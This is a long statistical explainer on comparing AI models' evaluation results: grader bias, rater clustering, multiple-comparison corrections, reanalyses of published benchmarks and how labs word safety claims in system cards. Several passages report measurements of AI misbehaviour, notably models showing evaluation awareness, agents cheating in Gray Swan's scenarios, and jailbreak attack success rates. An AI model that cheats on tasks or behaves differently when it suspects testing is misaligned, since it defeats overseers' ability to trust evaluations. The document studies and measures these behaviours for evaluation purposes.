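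Arawjo simulated significance tests on the raw scores of biased graders. Surprisingly, for ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures of agreement, and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For pass/fail results, the false positive rate fell as κ rose, but could still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81.

A likely explanation is that random grading errors lower agreement and widen the error bars. With fewer of these errors, agreement rises, the error bars narrow, and the remaining bias is easier to mistake for a real effect. Simulated graders without bias had the correct false positive rate at every level of agreement, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself.

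Arawjo found the same problem in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models graded the essays, and their average score agreed with two human raters at κ = 0.66 on a random sample. The automated scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores did not (p = 0.47).

Averaging over several graders removes only the errors they don't share. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three versions of the same grading instructions and found good agreement among them (κ = 0.75). But one model made all three judgments, and the paper acknowledges that they may share systematic errors.

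### Correcting the grader with a sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the grader's bias and subtracts it. For two models on the same items, it works as follows:

1. Grade both models' answers to every item automatically.
2. Choose some items at random, and have people label both models' answers to them.
3. On the labelled items, subtract the grader's gap between the models from the human one. The result is the correction.
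4. Add the correction to the grader's gap on the unlabelled items.
5. Calculate a standard error that includes the uncertainty of both parts.

Suppose people label 200 of the 4,000 items in the opening example and find 10 failures by model B that the grader missed. The correction is −5 points, and the grader's gap on the other 3,800 items is +5 points, so the estimated gap is zero, with a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. Using only the 200 human labels would widen the interval to about ±7.8 points. The combined method is more precise because people only have to estimate the grader's error, which varies less from item to item than the gap itself.

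Software usually adds a weight, λ, for the automated scores:

gap = λ × (grader's gap, unlabelled) + (human gap − λ × grader's gap, labelled)

With λ = 0, the formula ignores the grader. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the grader's bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's per-item differences follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, L labels out of N items are worth about

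L/(1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

labels without a grader. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using. Even at 0.4, 30 labels among 300 items are worth only about 47.

The labelled items have to be a random sample. If people label only flagged or doubtful answers, the correction accounts for the grader's errors on those answers only. The evaluator also can't use the same labels to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader would then be more accurate on the labelled items than on the others. Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 items for each model, with an absolute minimum of 15.

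Thirty labels may be far too few for a safety test. If the grader makes no errors on 30 answers, the method treats it as perfect, although by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 10%. Arawjo proposes adding two imaginary errors, one in each direction. Evaluators could instead label a larger share of the flagged answers, plus a random sample of the others, and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. For a test of 40 prompts, having people label all 80 answers is simpler.

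### A permutation test that uses both kinds of score

The usual test based on prediction-powered inference relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when there are few labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) presents a sign-flip version that avoids this approximation, and tests both versions on six sets of human-rated machine translations.

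The results support the correction. Intervals from one automated grader's raw scores contained the true gap only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals did so close to 95% of the time. The sign-flip test was more reliable than the z-test, which had more power but could produce too many false positives in simulations with few labels.

That reliability depends on a stronger symmetry assumption than the ordinary sign-flip test needs. The human and automated differences must be jointly symmetric around their averages, so reversing both deviations at once leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Pass/fail results can almost never meet this condition if the grader is biased. In the opening example, the automated differences average 0.05 but can only be −1, 0 or +1, so they can't be symmetric around that average. The main simulation by Gao and colleagues drew scores from a symmetric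 distribution, so it doesn't show how much asymmetry affects the test. The new test is therefore promising but not exact for pass/fail safety results.

### When the same people label many items

Human labels have errors too, and one person's errors tend to go in the same direction, since a strict rater is strict on every item. If R raters vary in strictness with variance τ², the variance of their average strictness is τ²/R, however many items each of them labels. Much of this error cancels when the same raters label both models' answers, but if different people label each model, the difference in their strictness becomes part of the measured gap between the models.

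In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of ignoring this dependence. They resampled real ratings to create two artificial models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses altered at random. They then compared methods that track raters across items with one that draws raters separately for each item.

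In the DICES data set, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when it kept them. In a second data set, where each group of raters labelled a batch of 20 online comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues tested only a few numbers of ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

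The simulated models differed, so these results show that ignoring raters exaggerates power, but they don't directly measure false positives. Still, treating 5,000 ratings from 123 people as independent is the same mistake as treating the variants of a scenario as independent.

Resampling can solve this problem, unlike grader bias. If the data identify each rater, the analyst can resample raters as well as items. *BayesJudge* (2026) instead models each rater's pattern of errors separately. But neither method can detect a mistake that all the raters share, such as misreading the instructions. Addressing such a mistake requires clearer criteria or a check by experts.

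### When the test conditions differ

Even with perfect grading, a comparison is unfair if the models were tested under different conditions. Suppose A and B each consistently fail their own 10% of a large pool of prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that A failed, A will fail all of them and B about 10%. Every resample of those prompts will show roughly the same gap, although the models are equally safe on the full pool. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing prompts without reference to either model's results, or by putting the same effort into finding failures in both.

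Technical settings can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and input filtering, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the recommended system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the rate was 47%. The test had only 100 prompts, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but not the drop to 47%.

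A third source of unfairness is that evaluators define success differently. The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer, but some evaluators allow one attempt per request and others allow hundreds.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The comparison allowed the first method 392 answers per request and the second only one. A method with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

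Repeated attempts also amplify grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and a request counts as a failure when any of its 100 answers is flagged, a model that never fails will appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

A reader also can't convert one definition into the other from the published rates. Suppose two models each fail 20% of single attempts. If one always fails the same 20% of requests, the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 attempts is still 20%. If the other has a 20% chance of failing any request on each attempt, that share is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they drew 49 answers per request from Llama 2 models. Raising the temperature hardly changed the single-attempt rate, except at the highest settings, but it raised the share of requests with at least one failure. An evaluator who has kept the result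 of every run can recalculate both models' rates under one definition, but otherwise someone has to run the test again.

### When the items don't represent the claim

A comparison with accurate labels and identical conditions can still use the wrong prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of prohibited use. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be harmless. A high "failure" rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety. More human labels of the answers wouldn't help, because the fault is in the prompts. The evaluator has to check each prompt against the policy and replace the ones that don't belong.

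A test set can also misrepresent real use even when each item is valid. Beyer and colleagues note that common safety data sets contain mainly short, repetitive, single-message requests in English. If the test covers the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, reweighting can correct the mismatch. Suppose model A fails 30% of prompts about weapons and 2% of prompts about medicine, while B fails 10% and 6%. Which model has the lower overall failure rate then depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt.

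| Share of weapons prompts | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% (expected use) | 4.8% | 6.4% |

B is safer on the test, but A would fail less often in use. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much worse failures about weapons are than other failures, which is a judgement about harm rather than sampling.

Reweighting requires an estimate of how common each kind of request is in real use, and the weighted result has its own standard error, which the bootstrap can estimate. But reweighting can't correct for kinds of request that the test leaves out. If all the prompts are in English, the evaluator has to write or collect prompts in other languages to learn how the models behave in those languages.

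## Do published differences between models survive reanalysis?

Correcting a biased grader or an unfair test requires new labels or new runs, but reanalysing the same numbers can reveal other weaknesses in published comparisons. For example, an evaluator may have compared many models without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### Nine models make 36 pairs

Nine models form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs. Suppose all nine are equally safe and an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be 84% (1 − 0.95^36). Each model appears in eight pairs, so the tests aren't independent, and in large samples the rate is closer to 57%.

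Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Without correction, the six pairwise z-tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulated evaluations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection but detects more real differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
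2. Multiply the smallest by 36, the next by 35, and so on down to 1.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Report a difference wherever the adjusted value is below 0.05.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however strongly the tests are correlated. Suppose 10 of the 36 pairs have no true difference. At most 26 pairs can come before the first of these in the sorted list, so the method multiplies that pair's p-value by at least 10. A false positive therefore requires one of the 10 p-values to be below 0.05/10, and the chance of that is at most 10 × 0.05/10 = 5%.

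Testing on too few scenarios can make any such correction impossible to pass. Comparing every pair among nine models takes 36 comparisons, so under Holm's correction the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/36 = 0.0014. A sign-flip test on eight scenarios can't give a p-value below 2/256 = 0.0078, so no pair could be significant, however different the models were. Eight scenarios are enough for at most six comparisons, which covers all the pairs among four models.

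### Shaffer's procedure

Holm's multipliers are sometimes larger than necessary, because some combinations of hypotheses are impossible. For example, if model A from the running example has a different failure rate from model C, which failed none of the 40 prompts, then model B can't have the same rate as both. So once an analyst finds a difference between A and C, at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's procedure uses this fact to lower the multipliers.

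| Pair | McNemar mid-p | After Holm | After Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| B and C | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| A and B | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.039 |

One difference remains significant under Holm's procedure, and all three do under Shaffer's. These p-values are still calculated as if the prompts were independent, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't good evidence about the models. With nine models, Holm's second multiplier is 35. Shaffer's is 28, because once one pair differs, at most eight models can all be alike, and eight models form 28 pairs.

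### Resampling all the models together

Holm and Shaffer allow for the worst possible correlation between the tests. The Romano-Wolf method estimates the actual correlation by resampling:

1. For each pair of models, divide the observed difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
2. Draw items with replacement, keeping all nine models' results on each item together. If the items are clustered, draw whole clusters.
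3. For each pair, subtract the observed difference from the resampled one and divide by the resampled standard error. Record only the largest of the 36 values, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the cut-off that this largest value exceeds 5% of the time. Report every pair whose observed t-statistic is beyond the cut-off.
5. Remove those pairs, find a new cut-off for the rest, and continue until no further pair passes.

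When the errors in two comparisons are correlated, the largest value tends to be smaller than it would be if they were unrelated, so the cut-off is lower. The reduction can be small. For nine models whose results are all equally correlated, the first cut-off in a large sample is about 3.10, compared with 3.20 for Bonferroni. The reduction is greater when several models are versions of one system, because their comparisons with any other model are nearly duplicates.

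Arawjo tested these corrections on simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 models. With 30 or more items, Romano-Wolf performed best, with a family-wise error rate close to 5% and slightly more power than a version that stops after the first cut-off. On real benchmark data, Romano-Wolf was unstable below about 20 items, while Shaffer's procedure was conservative at every size. Westfall-Young, a related method based on permutations, reached an error rate of 6.9% on 0/1 data with 50 items.

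Romano-Wolf also produced too many false positives on 0/1 data when almost all the results were the same, probably because step 3, like the studentised bootstrap, can divide by a standard error close to zero. Arawjo's rule is to use Shaffer's procedure for every comparison if any model has fewer than five 0s or fewer than five 1s.

Safety tests will often meet that condition. On 40 prompts, any model that fails fewer than five meets it, so including model C would rule out Romano-Wolf for the whole set. On 450 prompts, any model with a failure rate below about 1.1% meets it. So Shaffer's procedure on mid-p values is the better choice for most small safety comparisons. If the items are clustered, the p-values should come from a test on whole clusters.

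Confidence intervals need a correction too. When all the intervals should be right at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák method for tests of fewer than 100 items. With 36 pairs, this means using 99.86% intervals instead of 95% ones, which makes a standard interval about 63% wider. In the simulations, the method's average coverage for the whole set was at least 95% for every combination of data type and test size, although coverage was 89.7% in the worst single setting.

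### Nine models on MMLU

*evalci* uses Holm's procedure to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The scores range from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. In the table, the uncorrected p-values come from the usual formula for two separate samples, and the corrected ones come from *evalci*.

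| Neighbouring models | Gap | Uncorrected p | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 point | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.029 | 0.065 |

All eight gaps between neighbouring models would have been significant without a correction. Three were not significant after Holm's correction because there were three borderline results. Holm's procedure multiplies the three largest p-values by only 3, 2 and 1, and it would have done the same if the analyst had tested just the eight neighbouring pairs instead of all 36.

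The differences also only narrowly missed significance. Holm's procedure adjusts the uncorrected p-values in the table to 0.052, which is closer to the threshold than the 0.065 that *evalci* computed from random shuffles. The published scores are rounded to a tenth of a point, so the 1.3-point gap could be 1.4, which would be significant after correction.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *evalci* also offers, would have kept all eight gaps. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, rather than the chance of any false positive (the family-wise error rate). With this procedure, all 36 pairs would be significant on the uncorrected values above. It suits a search for differences worth studying further, but controlling the family-wise error rate is better when a single false claim about safety could affect a decision to release a model.

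### Rebuilding answers from averages

The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so *evalci* constructed substitutes. For each model, it made a list of 14,042 ones and zeros whose average matched the published score, then compared the lists with an unpaired permutation test. The lists contain no information about which questions each model got right.

*evalci* describes its count of three non-significant gaps as an upper bound, because a paired test on the real answers would have smaller standard errors and could only lower the count. This is right if the questions are independent, and the true count is then probably zero. The range of correlations that Anthropic reported between frontier models' scores starts at 0.3, and at that value the three adjusted p-values would fall to about 0.015.

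The bound may not hold if the questions are clustered. MMLU covers 57 subjects, with an average of about 246 questions each. If one model is better at law and another at chemistry, the differences between them are correlated within a subject. Suppose pairing halves the variance of a gap. Clustering cancels that gain when the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, reaches 2, where m is the number of questions per subject and ρ is the correlation within a subject. With 246 questions per subject, this happens when ρ is only about 0.004. If ρ were 0.02, the standard error would be about 1.7 times the one that *evalci* used, and a fourth gap, the 1.5 points between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, would no longer be significant either.

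The bound is reasonable for claims about new questions on the same 57 subjects, because variation between subjects doesn't add uncertainty there. The published averages can't give a bound for claims about new subjects, because they contain no information about the clustering.

### Six models with real answers

Mandujano Reyes had the answers to individual questions and compared six models of similar size on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, whether or not the tests were paired, and three still did after either Holm's or Bonferroni's correction. In a mixed-effects model, one of those three narrowly missed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, with p = 0.0034.

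The two lost differences don't show that the full benchmark's ranking is wrong. The 1,497 questions are a random eighth of the 12,032 with available answers. Using all of them would have cut the standard errors to about a third and might have restored both differences. Mandujano Reyes also chose models with close scores to make their order uncertain, so the share of differences that disappeared can't be applied to benchmarks in general.

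### GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested whether language models can reason about school mathematics. The researchers took 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They reported lower scores on the variants across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again. These were all open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. For each one, they fitted a mixed model:

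log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + β × variant + u_t

where p is the probability of a correct answer, "variant" is 1 for a changed problem and 0 for an original, and u_t describes the difficulty of template t, an original problem together with its 50 variants. They drew whole templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the mixed model each time. The p-value is twice the share of resamples in which β has the less common sign.

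The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After Holm's correction across the 20, it remained significant only for phi-2, a small model from Microsoft whose score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Resampling by template made these tests more sensitive. Under the usual formula, which treats every answer as independent, only 2 of the 20 models show a significant drop. Resampling templates keeps each original problem with its own variants, so their shared difficulty cancels out, as it does when two models answer the same items.

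Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had reported that the range did not increase significantly. When they added number size to the mixed model, the drop stayed significant for only four of the eight models, without a correction for multiple comparisons. They attribute the significance in the other four to number size, but the estimates support this less clearly than the p-values do. For gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times those on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. The p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, but the estimated drop hardly changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may explain much more of that drop.

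The reanalysis is good evidence against interpreting each model's drop as a failure of reasoning, but weaker evidence against a general decline. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. The p-values imply a standard error of 3 to 4 points for most models, so a true drop of 5 points would be significant only about 30% of the time. The 19 falls can't be treated as independent results, because every model answered the same 100 originals, which may have been easier than their variants. The right test would resample the templates, using the same draw for all 20 models, and recompute the average drop each time. Długosz and colleagues don't report this test.

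Their comparison with the original scores shows changes of up to 24 points in a model's drop between the two studies. But for five pairs of related models, it gives both models the same original-study figures for the variants, down to the error bars, so some of the largest changes are probably copying errors.

### Eight cases counted as 24

A much smaller study shows the effect of the resampling unit. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, compared AI code-review systems on eight files, each with a planted defect. Each system reviewed every file three times. The first analysis treated each system's 24 reviews as independent trials and used Fisher's exact test, which also ignores that the systems reviewed the same files. Kwon then applied a sign-flip test to the eight files.

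| Comparison | Defects found | Fisher's test, 24 trials | Sign-flip test, 8 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two review passes (second pass blind) and one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes (second pass sees another model's list) and an outside tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Neither difference was significant when tested by file. The three repetitions added little information, because in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. Two other comparisons weren't significant under either test.

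Correcting for the four comparisons would have been enough by itself to remove significance at the 0.05 level. Holm's procedure raises both Fisher p-values to 0.068, and with files as units the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.25.

The two systems differed on only five files, and all five favoured the system with two passes, so 0.0625 is the lowest p-value the exact test could have given. The mid-p version gives 0.031, which Holm's procedure raises to 0.125. With the file as the unit of analysis, the difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the mid-p test but not the exact test, and after Holm's correction it is not significant under either.

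Kwon's data also contain a more direct reason for doubt. The two-pass system made 22 detections, 20 of them in its first pass. The single-pass system made 14 with identical stored prompts. Six of the eight extra detections therefore came from differences between the two first passes, not from the second pass, which the comparison was meant to test.

More repetitions would not have fixed this. By Kwon's calculation, a design with eight files has 80% power only if one system wins on about 80% of files and never loses. If it wins on half and never loses, the study needs 15 files to reach that power. Kwon found the problem before publication, so no published claim was overturned, but the uncorrected p-values would have looked like two ordinary significant results.

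### What happens to safety results

Some safety comparisons have also changed under reanalysis. The difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Beyer and colleagues re-examined was no longer significant with human labels. Burnat and Davidson's main result on evaluation framing also lost significance when tested with a studentised bootstrap.

Large differences can survive reanalysis. The 19.8-point effect that Shang and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is almost seven clustered standard errors from zero, so correcting for multiple comparisons across all 20 models in the study would make no practical difference.

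Public data would allow more such checks. AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford research group, links to the results of 81 models on 450 prompts. The test measures whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It also includes similar prompts that are unsafe, to catch models that comply with everything. The results come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs.

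Comparing every pair of the 81 models would mean 3,240 tests. Two models would need at least 17 discordant items, all favouring the same model, for the smallest p-value to pass Holm's first step, which is a gap of 3.8 points. AIMS marks the test as saturated, so many of the leading models may be closer together than that. An analyst should also keep each harmless prompt in the same cluster as its unsafe lookalikes. Refusals of harmless prompts should be reported separately from compliance with unsafe ones, because a model that refuses too much could otherwise get the same score as one that refuses too little.

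The arithmetic from the capability cases also applies to safety tests, but the rates at which differences survive reanalysis do not carry over. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a correction changes the result only for gaps of about a point. On a test like the running example, with a standard error of 7.9 points, a single planned comparison needs a gap of about 15 points to be significant. The largest gap among nine models would need to be about 25 points. If scenarios were the units, the same large-sample formula would require about 40 points.

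The designs of the two smaller studies are closer to safety testing. GSM-Symbolic builds its items from templates, as many safety tests do, and Kwon's eight files with three runs each resemble a handful of scenarios with repeated attempts. But we can't use the share of results that failed in these reanalyses to predict how many safety comparisons would fail, because *evalci* and Mandujano Reyes examined models with close scores, and researchers are more likely to reanalyse a result they already doubt.

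### What changed each verdict

| Reanalysis | Before | After | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *evalci*, MMLU | 8 of 8 neighbouring gaps significant | 5 of 8 | Number of comparisons |
| Mandujano Reyes, MMLU-Pro | 5 of 15 pairs significant | 3 of 15 | Number of comparisons |
| Długosz and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic | Drops reported across 25 models | 8 of 20 significant, then 1 | Testing each model, then number of comparisons |
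| Kwon, code review | 2 of 4 comparisons significant | 0 of 4 | Resampling unit and test together, or number of comparisons alone |
| Burnat and Davidson, evaluation framing | p = 0.025 | p = 0.18 | Test |
| Beyer and colleagues, harmful requests | p ≈ 0.004 | p ≈ 0.38 | Grader |

When published differences don't survive reanalysis, the most common reason is that the p-values weren't corrected for the number of comparisons. This mainly affects differences with uncorrected p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. A reader can check for this without the original data by counting the comparisons and applying Holm's procedure to the published p-values.

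An error in the resampling unit is harder to detect and can be much larger. Holm's procedure can't correct it, because multiplying a p-value by 4 or 36 doesn't help if the p-value was wrong by a factor of a thousand. An analyst should choose the resampling unit first, then a test that works with that number of units, and then correct for the number of comparisons. For most of these steps, an outsider needs each model's result on every item, with cluster labels, not just averages.

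## How do AI laboratories report differences between models?

Developers publish many of their safety comparisons in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. (Google calls them model cards.) Developers often sum up a comparison in a word such as "safer" or "similar", and these claims need different evidence.

### "Safer", "similar" and "meet or exceed"

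OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In ordinary English, "significantly" means "by a lot", but a statistically significant gap can be small. An interval for the difference avoids this ambiguity because it shows the size of the gap and its uncertainty.

OpenAI took the requests for this comparison from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. The way it selected them can affect the measured difference between models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 requests, and testers keep the 200 that it happened to fail. An identical new model would fail about 40 of those 200, so the failure rate would seem to drop from 100% to 20%. Running the old model again on the same 200 requests would reveal the mistake, because it would also fail only about 40.

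OpenAI also reports a "Pareto improvement", meaning that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. This claim needs two significant results, one for each kind of request. The analyst doesn't have to correct for making two comparisons, because a single false positive isn't enough to support the claim. However, requiring both results lowers power. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both will be significant only 64% of the time.

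When it launched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model's level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a margin, the largest difference that would still count as similar. If both models misbehaved in 2% of test conversations, ruling out a difference of more than one percentage point with 80% power would take about 3,400 independent conversations per model.

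Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to behave like Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. Their successors also share a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The shared model is a good reason to expect similar behaviour where the safeguards don't apply, but the two products need separate tests on requests about cyberattacks or pathogens.

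In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "meet or exceed" the cybersecurity performance of Mythos 5. This resembles a non-inferiority claim, but a higher cybersecurity score means a more dangerous model. To reassure readers, an evaluator has to show that the new model is not much *more* capable than the old one, and a small test that finds no significant increase can't show that.

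Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note to it saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, which helps readers judge whether the test items are a fresh sample or resemble something the model has already learned to handle.

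Google spreads some of this information over several documents. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card compares the model with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but further details of the methods are on another page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to safety evaluation. Reusing a method makes successive models easier to compare if the items and the grader also stayed the same. If either changed, Google would have to rerun the older model.

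### Reading a rise from 36% to 43%

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they treat a situation as a test and let that affect what they do. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

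Whether these gaps are statistically significant depends on the number of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the difference between 43% and 36% becomes significant at about 370 conversations per model, and the difference between 36% and 35% at about 17,600. If the conversations were as strongly clustered as the prompts in the running example, the 370 would rise to about 950.

Anthropic's measurement tools could also work better on one model than on another. If they measure the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 more clearly than that of Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 would score higher even if it were no more aware of being tested.

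cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a low rate of misbehaviour would carry over to real use.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the rise from 64% to 94%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the share of appropriate responses in multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm rose from 64% to 94%, an increase that Anthropic calls statistically significant. Readers can infer a minimum number of conversations from these percentages, but not which significance test Anthropic used.

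If both models had the same number of conversations, each marked appropriate or not, the smallest number per model that could produce both percentages after rounding is 33, with 21 appropriate conversations for one model and 31 for the other. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 0.005. If the conversations were paired, the p-value would be largest if the models failed on entirely different ones. The 14 discordant conversations would then split 12–2, and the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.013.

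If the conversations are independent, the increase is significant at the 5% level under either test. It might not remain significant after correcting for all the other comparisons in a long system card. With 33 conversations, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value from Fisher's test stays below 0.05 only if there are nine or fewer comparisons. With 100 conversations, Fisher's p-value would be below one in a million before correction, so the number of comparisons would hardly matter.

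Clustering is a more serious problem. Suppose there were 50 conversations, made up of ten scenarios with five runs each. The new model would then have 47 appropriate conversations and the old one 32. All 15 extra conversations could come from three scenarios in which the old model always failed and the new one always succeeded. A sign-flip test by scenario would then give p = 2/8 = 0.25. If the improvement were spread over six scenarios, with none getting worse, p would be 0.031, and if it were spread over all ten, p would be 0.002.

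Pairing is more limited in multi-turn tests. Both models may start from the same scenario, but if a person or another AI model plays the user, later messages depend on each model's earlier replies. The scenario is therefore the natural unit for comparing the models, and the number of scenarios is the most useful figure for judging a reported difference between them.

### Which of Gray Swan's gaps are secure?

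An outside evaluator can run every developer's models on the same items. Gray Swan has done this for 20 models in a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat. The cheating rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1%.

Faisal gives one interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%, is just outside that interval, but the gap between the two models isn't necessarily significant, because Neon's rate is uncertain too. The interval for Opus 5.5 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If Neon's standard error were the same, an unpaired test of the 3.9-point gap would give p = 0.10.

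With the scenario as the resampling unit, the standard error of a gap depends on how much the gap varies between scenarios. The published averages don't include that variation, but they do limit it. In any one scenario, each model's cheating rate lies between 0 and 1, so the squared difference between two models can't exceed the sum of their rates. If their average rates are *a* and *b*, the standard error of the gap is therefore at most

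√((a + b − (b − a)²)/24)

The 24 is one less than the number of scenarios. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, as it is for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 − *a* − *b* replaces *a* + *b*. The limit is the worst case, in which each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario and the two models cheat in as few of the same scenarios as possible. The table applies this limit to some of the published rates.

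| Comparison | Gap | Largest possible standard error | Gap in standard errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 points | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | 46.8 points | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17.8 points | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 13.3 points | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 points | 5.9 | 1.2 |
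| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 points | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 points | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 points | 7.1 | 0.6 |

With 25 scenarios, a gap must be about 2.1 standard errors to be significant in a single planned comparison. The gaps in the first three rows reach that level even in the worst case. But 20 models form 190 pairs, and correcting for all of them raises the requirement to about 4.3 standard errors, which only the first gap is certain to meet.

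The difference in cheating rates between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is statistically significant under a sign-flip test. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8% over 25 scenarios, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates across the scenarios sum to only 0.2. Even if these failures were distributed in the way that most weakened the result, the p-value would be about 0.00003.

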